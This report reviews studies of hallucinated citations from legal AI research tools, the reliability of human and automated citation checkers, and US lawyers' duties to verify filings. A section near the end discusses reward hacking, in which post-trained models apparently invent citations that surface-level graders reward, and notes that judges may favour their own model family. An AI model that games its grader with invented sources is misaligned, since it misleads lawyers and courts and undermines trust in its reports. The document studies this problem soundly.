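Ask Practical Law AI had as low a hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI mainly because it often gave no complete answer. When it did give one, it was wrong about as often as GPT-4. The gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool is too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone. Allowing for sampling error, the hallucination rate is about 12–23% for Lexis+ AI and 27–39% for Westlaw's tool.

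Westlaw's longer answers may explain part of that gap. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough to count an answer as a hallucination. The hallucination rate therefore doesn't show what share of a tool's statements were false. But Westlaw's tool also did badly on simple questions. On 20 questions about established rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law, it hallucinated nine times, while GPT-4 did so once and Lexis+ AI never did.

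LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI soon after these tests, and the researchers did not assess it.

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson objected in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for research into cases and statutes, "which is not its intended use", and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' several requests for access to that tool, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). The company then gave them access. AI-Assisted Research was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

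Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied that internal tests had found about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", as quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The gap between this figure and 42% is partly due to definitions, because Magesh and colleagues did not count a correct answer as accurate if it lacked citations. If Thomson Reuters did count such answers, the fairer comparison may be with the 67% that contained no hallucination. The questions also differed. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones, and they say their rates are not estimates for everyday use. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining gap this difference explains without seeing Thomson Reuters' questions and grading rules. Dahn also encouraged customers to compare products themselves, but they would face the same grading problems.

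LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Legal Dive that the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination". LexisNexis wrote in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its promise was "not perfection" and concerned its linked citations. That promise relies on the narrow definition of hallucination discussed earlier.

In a later reply, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) raised a better objection, that the debate had ignored how much harm errors do and how useful an answer with an error can still be. The study's grading rules did ignore both, since a trivial false statement and a reversed holding each made an answer incorrect. Many of the published examples are serious, however, including several reversed holdings.

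### The Vals study compared AI products with lawyers

*VLAIR* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared lawyers with four newer products. Three of them, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, are built for legal work, and the fourth is ChatGPT. Six large law firms and other contributors helped produce the 200 questions and their reference answers. LawSites reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and that a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication. Vals AI discloses that at least one participating vendor is also its customer.

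A US law firm supplied the lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI and had two weeks to answer. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. They scored each answer on accuracy (50% of the total), authoritativeness (the quality of its citations, 40%), and appropriateness (its clarity and form, 10%).

The AI products scored 74–78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy, the lawyers averaged 71%, while ChatGPT and the legal products both averaged about 80%. On authoritativeness, the legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%.

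The lawyers wrote shorter answers than the AI products and lost points for leaving out parts of the reference answer, so their lower score doesn't mean that 31% of their answers were wrong. They had fewer scores of zero than the AI products. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations. The lawyers scored 18% because they gave the general definition and one ruling without explaining the exceptions, while the AI products, which did explain them, scored 80–100%.

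Another question was about California remedies when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers scored 100% and the AI products between 3% and 80%. The lawyers recognized that the question was about securities, while some of the products answered as if it were about real estate.

### What the authoritativeness score shows about support

The authoritativeness score mostly reflects whether an answer cited the authorities that the law firms expected. Graders gave it from 0 to 3 points:

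- 3 points if the citations included those in the reference answer, with at most minor errors of form
- 2 points if they were relevant and valid but weaker, for example because they came from a lower court
- 1 point if some expected citations appeared alongside others that did not support the answer, or if a statement clearly needed a citation and had none
- 0 points if there were no citations, or none that supported the answer

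Whether a citation supports its claim is only one part of the score, so a score of 76% does not mean that 76% of the citations supported their claims. An answer could get full points for citing the expected case even if it named the wrong page. The instructions also list amended or superseded law as an example of a source worth 2 points, so an outdated statute could earn two-thirds of the available points.

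The overall score can hide a bad citation as well. An answer with full points for accuracy and appropriateness but only 1 point for authoritativeness would score:

50 + (1/3 × 40) + 10 ≈ 73%

This is higher than the lawyers' average, even though the answer may contain a citation that does not support it.

To keep the grading blind, Vals AI removed links to proprietary databases, which would have revealed the product. It kept links to public sources, so graders could open those with one click but had to look up cases from private databases separately. They could also match case names against the reference answer without opening any of the cases. Vals AI does not report how often graders opened the sources, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the sources support the answers.

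At least two people graded each answer, and Vals AI averaged their scores. A third grader checked scores of zero. The report gives no figure for agreement, and the averages don't show it, since a 2 could come from two scores of 2 or from a 3 and a 1. ChatGPT once referred the user to official websites instead of attempting an answer. The instructions call for a zero when there is no response, but the graders gave it half a point on average, "for unknown reasons" according to the report.

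Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025. As far as it knew, none of the three legal products yet used "deep research", in which a system searches in several steps and then writes a long report. The results are weak evidence about legal products that have since added it.

### Where experts disagree

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five human experts rank deep research reports by overall quality, though the reports were in computer science, not law. Two experts ranked each set of three reports. They agreed on only 55% of the pairs of reports when a tie called by just one expert counted as a disagreement. A more lenient treatment of ties raised agreement to 82.9%.

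The experts also agreed more often when comparing two systems of clearly different quality (73%) than when comparing the two best (55%). An agreement rate from one study therefore doesn't apply to another with harder comparisons, and reviewers will agree more on a set with many obvious errors than on one with subtle errors.

The experts disagreed about what makes a good report. One expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether the sources supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues recommend asking about each quality separately. This is good advice for law too, because a lawyer may prefer one answer to another without having checked its citations.

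In a follow-up, 15 researchers assessed 80 claims alongside excerpts from the cited sources. They marked a claim as fully supported only if the sources backed every part of it. Their verdicts matched an automated judge's for 69% of claims. When they differed, the automated judge was usually more lenient. The researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing, and leaving those out raised agreement to 75%.

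Hwang and colleagues conclude that unclear claims caused much of the disagreement. But a quarter of the verdicts still differed after they removed the Elicit claims, so unclear wording in Elicit's reports explains only part of the disagreement. Because the comparison is between people and a model, it does not show how often the researchers agreed with one another.

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied software that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case. Two programs picked out passages meant to explain each prediction. The disagreement in the title is between a legal expert and these programs. The expert reviewed passages from ten cases and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. One program's passages failed both tests in nine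 cases, and the other's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", so rejecting them took little legal judgment.

The evidence on agreement comes from the training phase. Four legal experts wrote the reviewing guidelines while working through 12 pilot decisions and discussing their disagreements. They then labeled 329 passages from five further cases as supporting the outcome or not. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but works for more than two reviewers), was 0.73 for one program's passages and 0.53 for the other's.

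Even after training, the experts did not apply the label "support" uniformly. But the lower figure may exaggerate their disagreement, because the majority labeled more than 90% of the passages as unsupportive, and such an imbalance can lower alpha just as it lowers kappa. Only one expert assessed the passages in the main study, so agreement could not be measured for those results.

### How reviewing conditions affect the result

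| Review | What reviewers saw | Reference answer | Agreement between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Whole answers with citations | For many questions | 85.4% on 48 answers |
| Vals AI | Whole answers, without proprietary links | Yes | Not reported |
| Hwang and colleagues, rankings | Three full reports | No | 55% |
| Hwang and colleagues, claims | One claim with excerpts | No | Not reported |
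| Namazov and colleagues, training | Passages highlighted in the case | Outcome known | Alpha of 0.73 and 0.53 |

The tasks differ too much for these figures to show which conditions work best. None of the studies gave the same items to reviewers with and without the passage, a reference answer, or a deadline. The studies do show some of the advantages and risks of each approach.

Displaying the passage saves the reviewer a search and makes it harder to approve a citation without reading anything. But it can leave out text that changes the passage's meaning. A reviewer who saw only the background section of *Byrd* would not know that the court struck down the Missouri law described there. In their guidelines, Namazov and colleagues let reviewers look outside a passage to find a missing subject, the meaning of a pronoun or a definition, and told them to reject a passage if the complete sentence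 would contradict it. A tool that displays an excerpt could likewise show the surrounding paragraphs and state what the court decided.

Vals AI supplied a reference answer so that reviewers would not have to research the question themselves, but a reference answer can be out of date. One question asked how many states required hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer, dated March 2025, was three, including Colorado, whose program was due to end on July 1. Vals AI collected responses in July, by which time ChatGPT's answer of two was correct. Vals AI allowed graders to depart from the reference answer when they noticed minor errors, but a grader who relied on it completely would have marked ChatGPT's correct answer wrong.

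Using two reviewers helps only if their verdicts are combined sensibly. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of bad citations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, like the checker in the first section, and their mistakes are independent. If a flag from either reviewer is enough, they catch 96% of bad citations but wrongly flag 19% of good ones. If both must flag a citation, they wrongly flag 1% of good citations but catch 64% of bad ones.

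Reviewers often make related mistakes. Two lawyers who see the same positive symbol beside *Reynolds* may both miss that the case relies on *Casey*. A second reviewer is more useful if they start differently, for example by checking the current law before reading the answer.

Reviewer errors also matter more as research tools improve. For a reviewer with a given recall and false positive rate:

measured share of bad citations = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

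A careful reviewer might catch 90% of bad citations and wrongly flag 5% of good ones. If 30% of citations are bad, that reviewer will report about 30.5%, which is nearly right. If only 2% are bad, the reviewer will report 6.7%, more than three times the true share. Ordinary human review was good enough to show that the 2024 products were far from free of hallucinations. To show that a tool has an error rate of 1% or 2%, researchers would need to recheck the flagged citations and a sample of the ones that passed.

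### How long review takes, and what reviewers overlook

Careful review is slow. Experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues took 45–50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and about 90 minutes when they also rated relevance and coverage and checked five to eight central claims in each report. The human rights experts spent roughly an hour on each decision. These times don't directly measure how long a lawyer needs to check a citation.

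The lawyers in the Vals study took an average of about 23 minutes to research and answer a question, according to LawSites. If a generated answer has eight citations and a lawyer spends three minutes on each, checking takes 24 minutes, about as long as answering the question without AI. The lawyer may still save time if only two or three citations matter to the client's case, or if the tool finds an authority the lawyer would have missed.

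Magesh and colleagues describe a difficult choice for lawyers, who can check everything and lose much of the promised efficiency, or check less and risk neglecting their professional duties. They quote a 2024 article on law firms' own tests, which found that the need for checking "makes any efficiency gains difficult to measure".

None of the four studies observed lawyers using a research tool in ordinary work, so they cannot show how often lawyers open the cited sources or whether a fluent answer makes them less likely to do so. Magesh and colleagues argue that a real link can mislead users about an answer's reliability, but they did not test this on users. Researchers could test it directly by giving lawyers answers with known bad citations, showing a model's explanation to only some of the lawyers, and recording which sources each lawyer opened and which errors each caught.

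The closest evidence comes from another follow-up by Hwang and colleagues. They showed experts 151 places where an automated judge had disagreed with the experts' marking of irrelevant passages in reports, along with the judge's reasoning where available. The experts kept their own verdict only 15–17% of the time. Otherwise they adopted the judge's verdict or called the difference subjective. Experts who had written the question themselves, about a topic they knew intimately, were less likely to adopt the judge's verdict than those reviewing questions in or near their field.

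Some of those changes may have been corrections, since there was no independent right answer to check them against. The experts judged relevance rather than support, and they recorded their own verdicts before they saw the model's. A lawyer who reads a model's explanation first has no earlier verdict to compare it with, so a checking tool could reasonably withhold its explanation until the lawyer has read the passage and decided.

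## What an automated judge's scores can and cannot establish

Grading thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so large evaluations usually rely on an automated judge. To check whether the judge can be trusted, experts and the judge label the same sample of citations. If they mostly agree, the developer uses the judge to label the rest and reports the share it flags as the share of bad citations.

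An automated judge's agreement with a checked sample of citations supports its scores on the remaining citations only if the agreement reflects an ability to recognize bad citations, the remaining citations resemble the sample, and the judge makes few errors compared with the number of bad citations. This inference also assumes that any database behind the verdicts is nearly complete and that nobody has trained the graded system on the same judge's verdicts.

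### What agreement on a sample means

The kappa of −0.07 for Verma's three analysts, despite unanimous labels on eight of ten citations, comes from how rare one of the labels was. The published figures fit a sample in which 28 of the 30 labels were the same and the two exceptions fell on different citations. On each of those two citations, only one of the three possible pairs of analysts agreed, so the average agreement between pairs was:

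(8 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.867

Kappa estimates chance agreement by drawing two labels at random from the pool of 30. These would match with probability (28/30)² + (2/30)² = 0.876, slightly more often than the analysts did:

kappa = (0.867 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) = −0.07

Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement as 2 × (28/30) × (2/30) = 0.124, on the assumption that people rarely guess when nearly all the labels are the same. The resulting AC1 is 0.85.

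Verma takes the high AC1 as a sign of genuine agreement, which is fair for the common label. But both times an analyst used the rare label, the other two disagreed, so these ten citations provide no evidence that the analysts can agree on when to use it. On ten citations from court opinions, where the labels were much more evenly divided, the analysts were unanimous on nine and kappa was 0.86.

A clearer approach is to report agreement separately for each label. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, did this for 300 citations in AI-written answers about scientific papers. GPT-4o and AttrScore, a small model built to check citations, agreed on 92% of them. But the published percentages imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, with only 5 in common. Agreement on flags counts each shared flag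 twice, once for each model:

(2 × 5) / (2 × 5 + 8 + 15) = 0.30

A developer who saw only the 92% would think that the two were interchangeable, although they would send a lawyer to mostly different citations.

The number of labels matters too. GANDR's audit had an F1 of 0.84 at finding claims that needed attention, but a kappa of only 0.275 against the human reviewers when all four labels counted. The results that Qian and colleagues report imply this table:

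| | Audit flagged | Audit passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: needs attention | 77 | 11 | 88 |
| Reviewers: supported | 19 | 24 | 43 |
| Total | 96 | 35 | 131 |

Of the 77 correct flags, only 36 had the right label. The other 41 count as agreement on the yes-or-no question but as errors in the four-label comparison. The two reviewers agreed with each other on all four labels with a kappa of 0.85, so the labels were clear enough for people to apply.

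Even the yes-or-no result is less impressive than it looks. Two-thirds of these claims needed attention, so a program that flagged every claim would have had an F1 of 0.80. The audit also wrongly flagged 19 of the 43 claims that didn't need attention (44%).

The audit's 88% recall depends on the sample, which contained equal numbers of each of the audit's four labels, so the audit had flagged about three-quarters of the claims. Of the 35 claims it passed, 11 were bad. If the audit passed 80% of the claims in ordinary answers, and its error rates for passed and flagged claims stayed the same, its recall would be only about 39%.

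### Whether scores carry over to new material

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tests whether a scoring method that works on one set of questions also works on others. It compares eight automatic scorers, ranging from simple word overlap to small models trained on entailment, with human labels for 1,610 claims from four datasets. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

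No scorer counted as transferable, which required staying within the 95% confidence interval of the best scorer on all four datasets. The table shows results for three of the scorers on three of those datasets and on HAGRID, a separate set of 2,150 claims.

| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | Stanford-GenSearch | HAGRID (long answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
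| BERTScore, which compares word embeddings | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| MiniCheck, built to check claims against documents | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but performed close to guessing on LFQA. Long answers alone don't explain the failure, because the model was also the best on HAGRID. LFQA's evidence is much longer than HAGRID's, which may matter for court opinions, but Ding and colleagues could not isolate the cause.

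Testing scorers on several datasets did not reliably identify the best one for a new dataset. When Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on the fourth, it fell short of the best available scorer by an average of 0.17 AUROC. They therefore recommend comparing scorers on human-labeled examples from the material a developer wants to grade.

Claude Opus 4.8, a large model given a written prompt, was steadier. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets and always did better than guessing. However, it cost about 100 times as much, and 15% of its replies contained no usable score.

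None of these datasets is specific to law, but Verma's results show a similar problem in US legal writing. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, given the same prompt for both, caught 82% of the wrong pages in briefs but only 60% of those in court opinions. A recall figure from briefs would therefore be much too high for opinions.

### Disputed citations

A sample can also resemble the new material overall and still provide little evidence about the hardest citations. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, 2026) compared eight automated judges on a long report about 25 topics, including Amtrak and beekeeping. They planted errors in about 60% of the report's claims. For example, they described a Taylor series as a finite sum, although the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one.

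The report contained 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. Six models, two of which were also among the eight being tested, first labeled every pair for relevance and factual support. A human reviewer then checked the labels and settled the disagreements. The models disagreed about factual support for 115 pairs, and each model matched the reviewer's verdict on only 43–67% of these.

The figures are low partly because these pairs were selected for disagreement, and when models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, at least one must be wrong. The models had given the same answer on the other 509 pairs, and the reviewer confirmed those labels, so the same six models matched the final labels on about 90–94% of all 624 pairs. A developer could truthfully report 90% agreement for a model that did worse than chance on the disputed citations. The reviewer also saw the models' verdicts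 before deciding, which may have raised the agreement.

On factual support, the differences among the eight automated judges were too small to rank them, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. They rejected most of the planted errors, from about 86% of the subtlest kinds to nearly all of the reversed claims. Their main mistake was rejecting good citations, with false positive rates between 18% and 47%. (Leung and colleagues use "false positive" for the opposite mistake, accepting a bad citation.)

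### Planted and natural errors

Researchers often use planted errors because they know where the errors are, but planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones. Goo and colleagues set AttrScore's threshold so that it caught 90% of mismatched passages taken from elsewhere in the same scientific paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of 71 claims that human annotators had marked as contradicted by the evidence. The evidence for these claims was about the right subject, so AttrScore scored them much higher than the mismatched passages. Goo and colleagues chose this second set to be especially hard, and expect real errors to fall between the two.

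Some planted errors are easy to detect because they leave an obvious trace. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, trained a small model to tell real citations to Ukrainian statutes from altered ones, and it was right 99.7% of the time. But one kind of alteration changed the article number to one between 9000 and 9999, far higher than any in the codes. Both versions of each text came from the same template and differed only in the citation. Ovcharov concludes that the model could solve most of the task without knowing any law.

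Planted errors can also make a checker look worse than it is, for example when one of Verma's altered page numbers still leads to a page that supports the claim. Verma had first asked a language model to alter the text around the citations, but it often changed passages unrelated to the citation being tested.

### When bad citations are rare

Suppose an automated judge checks 1,000 citations, 50 of which point to the wrong page, and has the same error rates Verma measured on court opinions. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning had a recall of 59.8% and a false positive rate of 13.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 36.5% and a false positive rate of 4.1%.

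| | GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad citations caught | 30 | 18 |
| Bad citations missed | 20 | 32 |
| Good citations flagged | 124 | 39 |
| Precision | 19% | 32% |
| Share of all citations flagged | 15.4% | 5.7% |
| Bad citations among those passed | 2.4% | 3.4% |

About four in five of GPT-5.4's flags are false alarms, because good citations outnumber bad ones 19 to 1. A pass from either model gives only mild reassurance, since 95% of the citations were good to begin with.

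The share of citations a judge flags is also a poor estimate of the share that are bad. GPT-5.4 flags three times as many citations as are bad. Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to the true 5%, but only because its 39 false alarms roughly offset the 32 bad citations it misses. It would still flag 4.1% if none of the citations were bad, and only 7.3% if 10% were bad.

Goo and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran five checkers on the same set of real AI-written answers. The share of citations marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. Three of the checkers were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones, so much of the difference came from how strict each one was. The strictest rejected 75% of the supported claims in a human-labeled test. A vendor could therefore report a much lower error rate just by choosing a more lenient checker.

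### Correcting for known errors

If the error rates are known, a researcher can correct the result. The earlier formula for the share of citations that a human reviewer reports as bad applies here too. Solving it for the true share gives:

true share = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For GPT-5.4:

(0.154 − 0.131) / (0.598 − 0.131) ≈ 0.05

The formula recovers the right answer, but only because the example uses exactly the right error rates. Here is what happens if the researcher is slightly wrong about the false positive rate, which is really 13.1%:

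| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected share of bad citations |
|---|---|
| 11.1% | 8.9% |
| 13.1% | 5.0% |
| 15.1% | 0.7% |
| 16.0% | −1.3% |

Each percentage point of error in the false positive rate changes the corrected result by about two points, or by about three for Claude Opus 4.6, because that model's recall and false positive rate are closer together. Correcting GPT-5.4's results on opinions with its error rates from briefs would change the 5% to about 1.5%.

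Measuring the false positive rate precisely requires experts to label many good citations. With 200 labeled, a rate of 13.1% has a margin of error of almost five points, so the corrected share could be off by nine or ten points. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 4,400.

Comparisons between two tools are more robust. If the automated judge has the same error rates on both, the false positive rate drops out of the numerator:

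difference in true shares = difference in flag rates / (recall − false positive rate)

A small error in the false positive rate then changes the gap only slightly and does not change which tool ranks higher.

That advantage disappears if the automated judge is more lenient toward one of the tools, and models may favor text written by models from their own family. Suppose two tools each have 5% bad citations, but GPT-5.4 wrongly flags 11.1% of the good citations from the first and 13.1% of those from the second. A researcher who corrected both results with the 13.1% rate would report error rates of about 1% for the first tool and 5% for the second.

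It is unknown how much an automated judge favors text from its own model when checking legal citations. Qian and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7, which comes from a different family than their drafting model, to grade whether the answers reached the right conclusion. But GANDR's audit uses the same model as the drafter, and they acknowledge that it could favor that model's text. They did not measure this effect. A researcher could measure it by comparing the audit's false positive rates on human-labeled citations in drafts from several model families.

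### Gaps in the reference database

Ovcharov measured how much gaps in a database can distort a reported error rate. Four models answered 100 Ukrainian legal questions, and a program checked whether the statute articles they cited appeared in a collection of citations from court decisions. The collection grew from about 467,000 citation records in May 2026 to 331 million by the summer, as the project processed more decisions.

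About 15–21% of the citations looked invented when checked against the smaller collection, but only 0.1–1.1% did when the same answers were checked against the larger one. The larger collection also included more types of law, so Ovcharov simulated shrinking it to the size of the smaller one while keeping the types the same. This reproduced the original scores to within about two percentage points on average, which is strong evidence that coverage caused the difference. Every model's score was within two points of its final value only once the collection reached about 54 million records.

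The missing articles also created false patterns. Answers about family and labor law looked especially unreliable mainly because the smaller collection held few citations to those codes. In answers from a fifth system, all 54 different articles flagged were real. They included six consecutive articles of the Customs Code on liability for customs violations, which the system had cited in reply to a question on that subject.

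Checking against the larger collection flagged only four articles cited by the four main models. Two were clearly invented, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. The third was a real article that no court in the collection had cited, and Ovcharov could not determine whether the fourth had been repealed or never existed. With so few errors left, 100 questions were not enough to show that any of the four models was more reliable than another.

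These results cover only whether the cited sources exist, not whether they support the claims they are cited for. Anyone reporting an error rate should name the database and its date. The project overwrote the smaller collection during routine updates, so nobody can rerun the original test.

### Training a system against its own grader

Developers can use an automated judge to train a system as well as to grade it. In reinforcement learning, the system writes many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The judge's mistakes then become part of what the system learns.

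Leung and colleagues point out that an automated judge rewards a system for producing bad citations when it accepts them, and may teach the system to hedge or cite less when it rejects good ones. They did not train a system to test this. They cite earlier work in which gains measured by a weak automated judge did not hold up under stronger ones, but also work in which imperfect feedback still improved a model substantially. Training on an automated judge's verdicts can therefore be worthwhile, but those verdicts are then poor evidence of how well the training worked.

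Suppose, as an extreme case, that training eliminated every bad citation GPT-5.4 can catch and none of those it misses. The 50 bad citations in the example would fall to 20, but GPT-5.4's recall on those 20 would be zero. The correction formula, still using the old recall of 59.8%, would give a result slightly below zero, and the developer would wrongly conclude that no bad citations were left.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs that something similar has already happened. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models, some before and some after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after.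 Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained versions but not in those without post-training.

Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A grader that doesn't open the sources could therefore reward invented ones.

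But Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise the rate most on questions where inventing a source was most tempting, and it did not. The post-trained models may simply have been following the instruction to give citations. Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven", and settling it would require changing the reward during training.

### Human labels, error bounds and triage

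The most direct remedy is to have people label some of the citations that the automated judge has just graded, instead of relying on error rates from another study. In the example with 1,000 citations, lawyers could read all 154 that GPT-5.4 flagged and a random 200 of the 846 it passed. They would expect to find 30 bad citations in the first group and about 5 in the second:

30 + (5/200) × 846 ≈ 51 bad citations, or 5.1%

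The 95% confidence interval is about 3.7–7.9%. This estimate doesn't depend on any assumed recall or false positive rate, and it would still work after training changed the kinds of errors the system makes. A random sample of 354 citations would give only a slightly wider interval, but the lawyers would find about 18 bad citations instead of 35. The method assumes that the lawyers are right.

Goo and colleagues go further and propose setting a guaranteed minimum recall. They start with citations that people have labeled as unsupported, have the checker score each one, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To catch at least 90% of unsupported citations with 99 labeled examples, the developer flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th score on the list. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere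 in the ranking, so the chance of catching it is at least 90%.

The guarantee covers recall, the share of errors the checker catches, and doesn't limit false alarms. It holds on average over many possible sets of labeled examples, and only if new errors resemble the labeled ones. The contradicted claims above did not, and recall was 37% instead of the promised 90%. Goo and colleagues could restore the 90% by recalibrating on the harder claims, but the checker then flagged about 46% of all citations in the AI-written answers.

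One recommendation is to label at least 200 flagged citations from the system that a developer plans to check. But flagged citations leave out the errors that the checker already misses, so a threshold based on them would probably catch fewer bad citations than promised. If 5% of citations are bad, collecting 200 bad ones without this bias would mean reading about 4,000.

Using several automated judges is cheaper, but their agreement does not prove that they are right. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label the same 160 claims. The two models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but much less with the human labels (about 0.47). On one of the four datasets, their kappa with each other was 0.90, yet both often differed from the humans. Goo and colleagues likewise argue that a majority vote still has nothing to be checked against.

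The error rates are good enough for deciding which citations a person reads first. In the example, a citation that GPT-5.4 flags is about eight times as likely to be wrong as one it passes. A lawyer who checked the 154 flagged citations would find 30 of the 50 errors, compared with about 8 in a random 154. If the lawyer stopped there, 20 wrong page numbers would remain in the filing.

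## Who must check citations under present rules

In US courts, the person who signs a filing is responsible for its citations, even if a program or colleague supplied them. Most of the rules that impose this duty are older than generative AI. Courts in other countries have mostly reached the same result, but they differ in what a lawyer has to certify and how.

### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers papers filed in federal trial courts. It applies to anyone who signs, files, submits or later advocates a paper, according to the text quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026). That person must make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" before certifying that the legal arguments have a basis in law. The standard is objective, so a lawyer who sincerely believed an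 invented case was real can still violate the rule. Courts assess the inquiry as of the time of signing.

A court can act on its own by ordering the lawyer to explain why it should not impose a sanction. An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the lawyer, who then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A lawyer who corrects a bad citation within that time can avoid an opponent's motion, but not necessarily the court's own order.

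Rule 11 does not apply in federal appeals courts, which can discipline lawyers under their own rules. All federal courts also have inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process, though they ordinarily must find bad faith before using it.

A correct legal argument does not excuse an invented citation. In *Withers*, two briefs by the city's lawyer, Kathryn Williams, cited four cases that the court could not find. She maintained that existing law supported her arguments but conceded a violation, and the court found that she had broken Rule 11 by failing to verify her authorities.

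Rule 11 does not let a court fine a client for a lawyer's unsupported legal arguments, but state courts may penalize the client too. In *Ader*, a New York case described in American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the judge ordered both the defendants and their lawyers to pay for the delay that false citations caused.

### Professional conduct rules and Opinion 512

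Lawyers also answer to the body that licenses them. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organization, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only in the version their state has adopted. Four of them bear on generated answers:

- Rule 1.1 requires competence, including the thoroughness and preparation that the matter reasonably needs. A comment to the rule tells lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.
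- Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court, and requires the lawyer to correct a material one already made. Lawyers must also disclose controlling authority that they know is directly against them, if the other side has not cited it.
- Rule 5.1 requires managers and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's other lawyers follow the rules.
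- Rule 5.3 extends similar duties to help from nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside services.

Rule 3.3 covers only knowing falsehoods, so a lawyer who files an invented case without checking it may not have violated that rule yet, but may already have violated Rules 1.1 and 11. Once somebody points out the error, the lawyer knows about it and has to correct it honestly. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations and then told the court that he had submitted a draft by mistake, without mentioning that he had used AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he knowingly violated his duty of candor by giving this explanation.

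In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied the Model Rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory. It wrote that the amount of checking required by Rule 1.1 depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on some of a client's contracts and found its summaries accurate might not have to read the rest. A tool designed for legal work may also need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it.

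The opinion is stricter for court filings. Lawyers must review the output, including its analysis and citations, before submitting it, and correct any misstatements of law or missing controlling authority. Firm managers must set clear policies on AI use.

The allowance for tested tools makes sense for sorting contracts, but a few good experiences with a tool are weak evidence that its citations are reliable. If 5% of a tool's citations are bad, a lawyer who checks 20 will find no errors about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

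### Whether a reputable tool is an excuse

Courts have not accepted a tool's reputation as a substitute for checking. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 federal case in Los Angeles, a lawyer prepared an outline with Google's Gemini and two Thomson Reuters products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. Colleagues at a second firm used the outline in a brief without checking the citations. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The special master, a retired judge handling part of the case, ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000.

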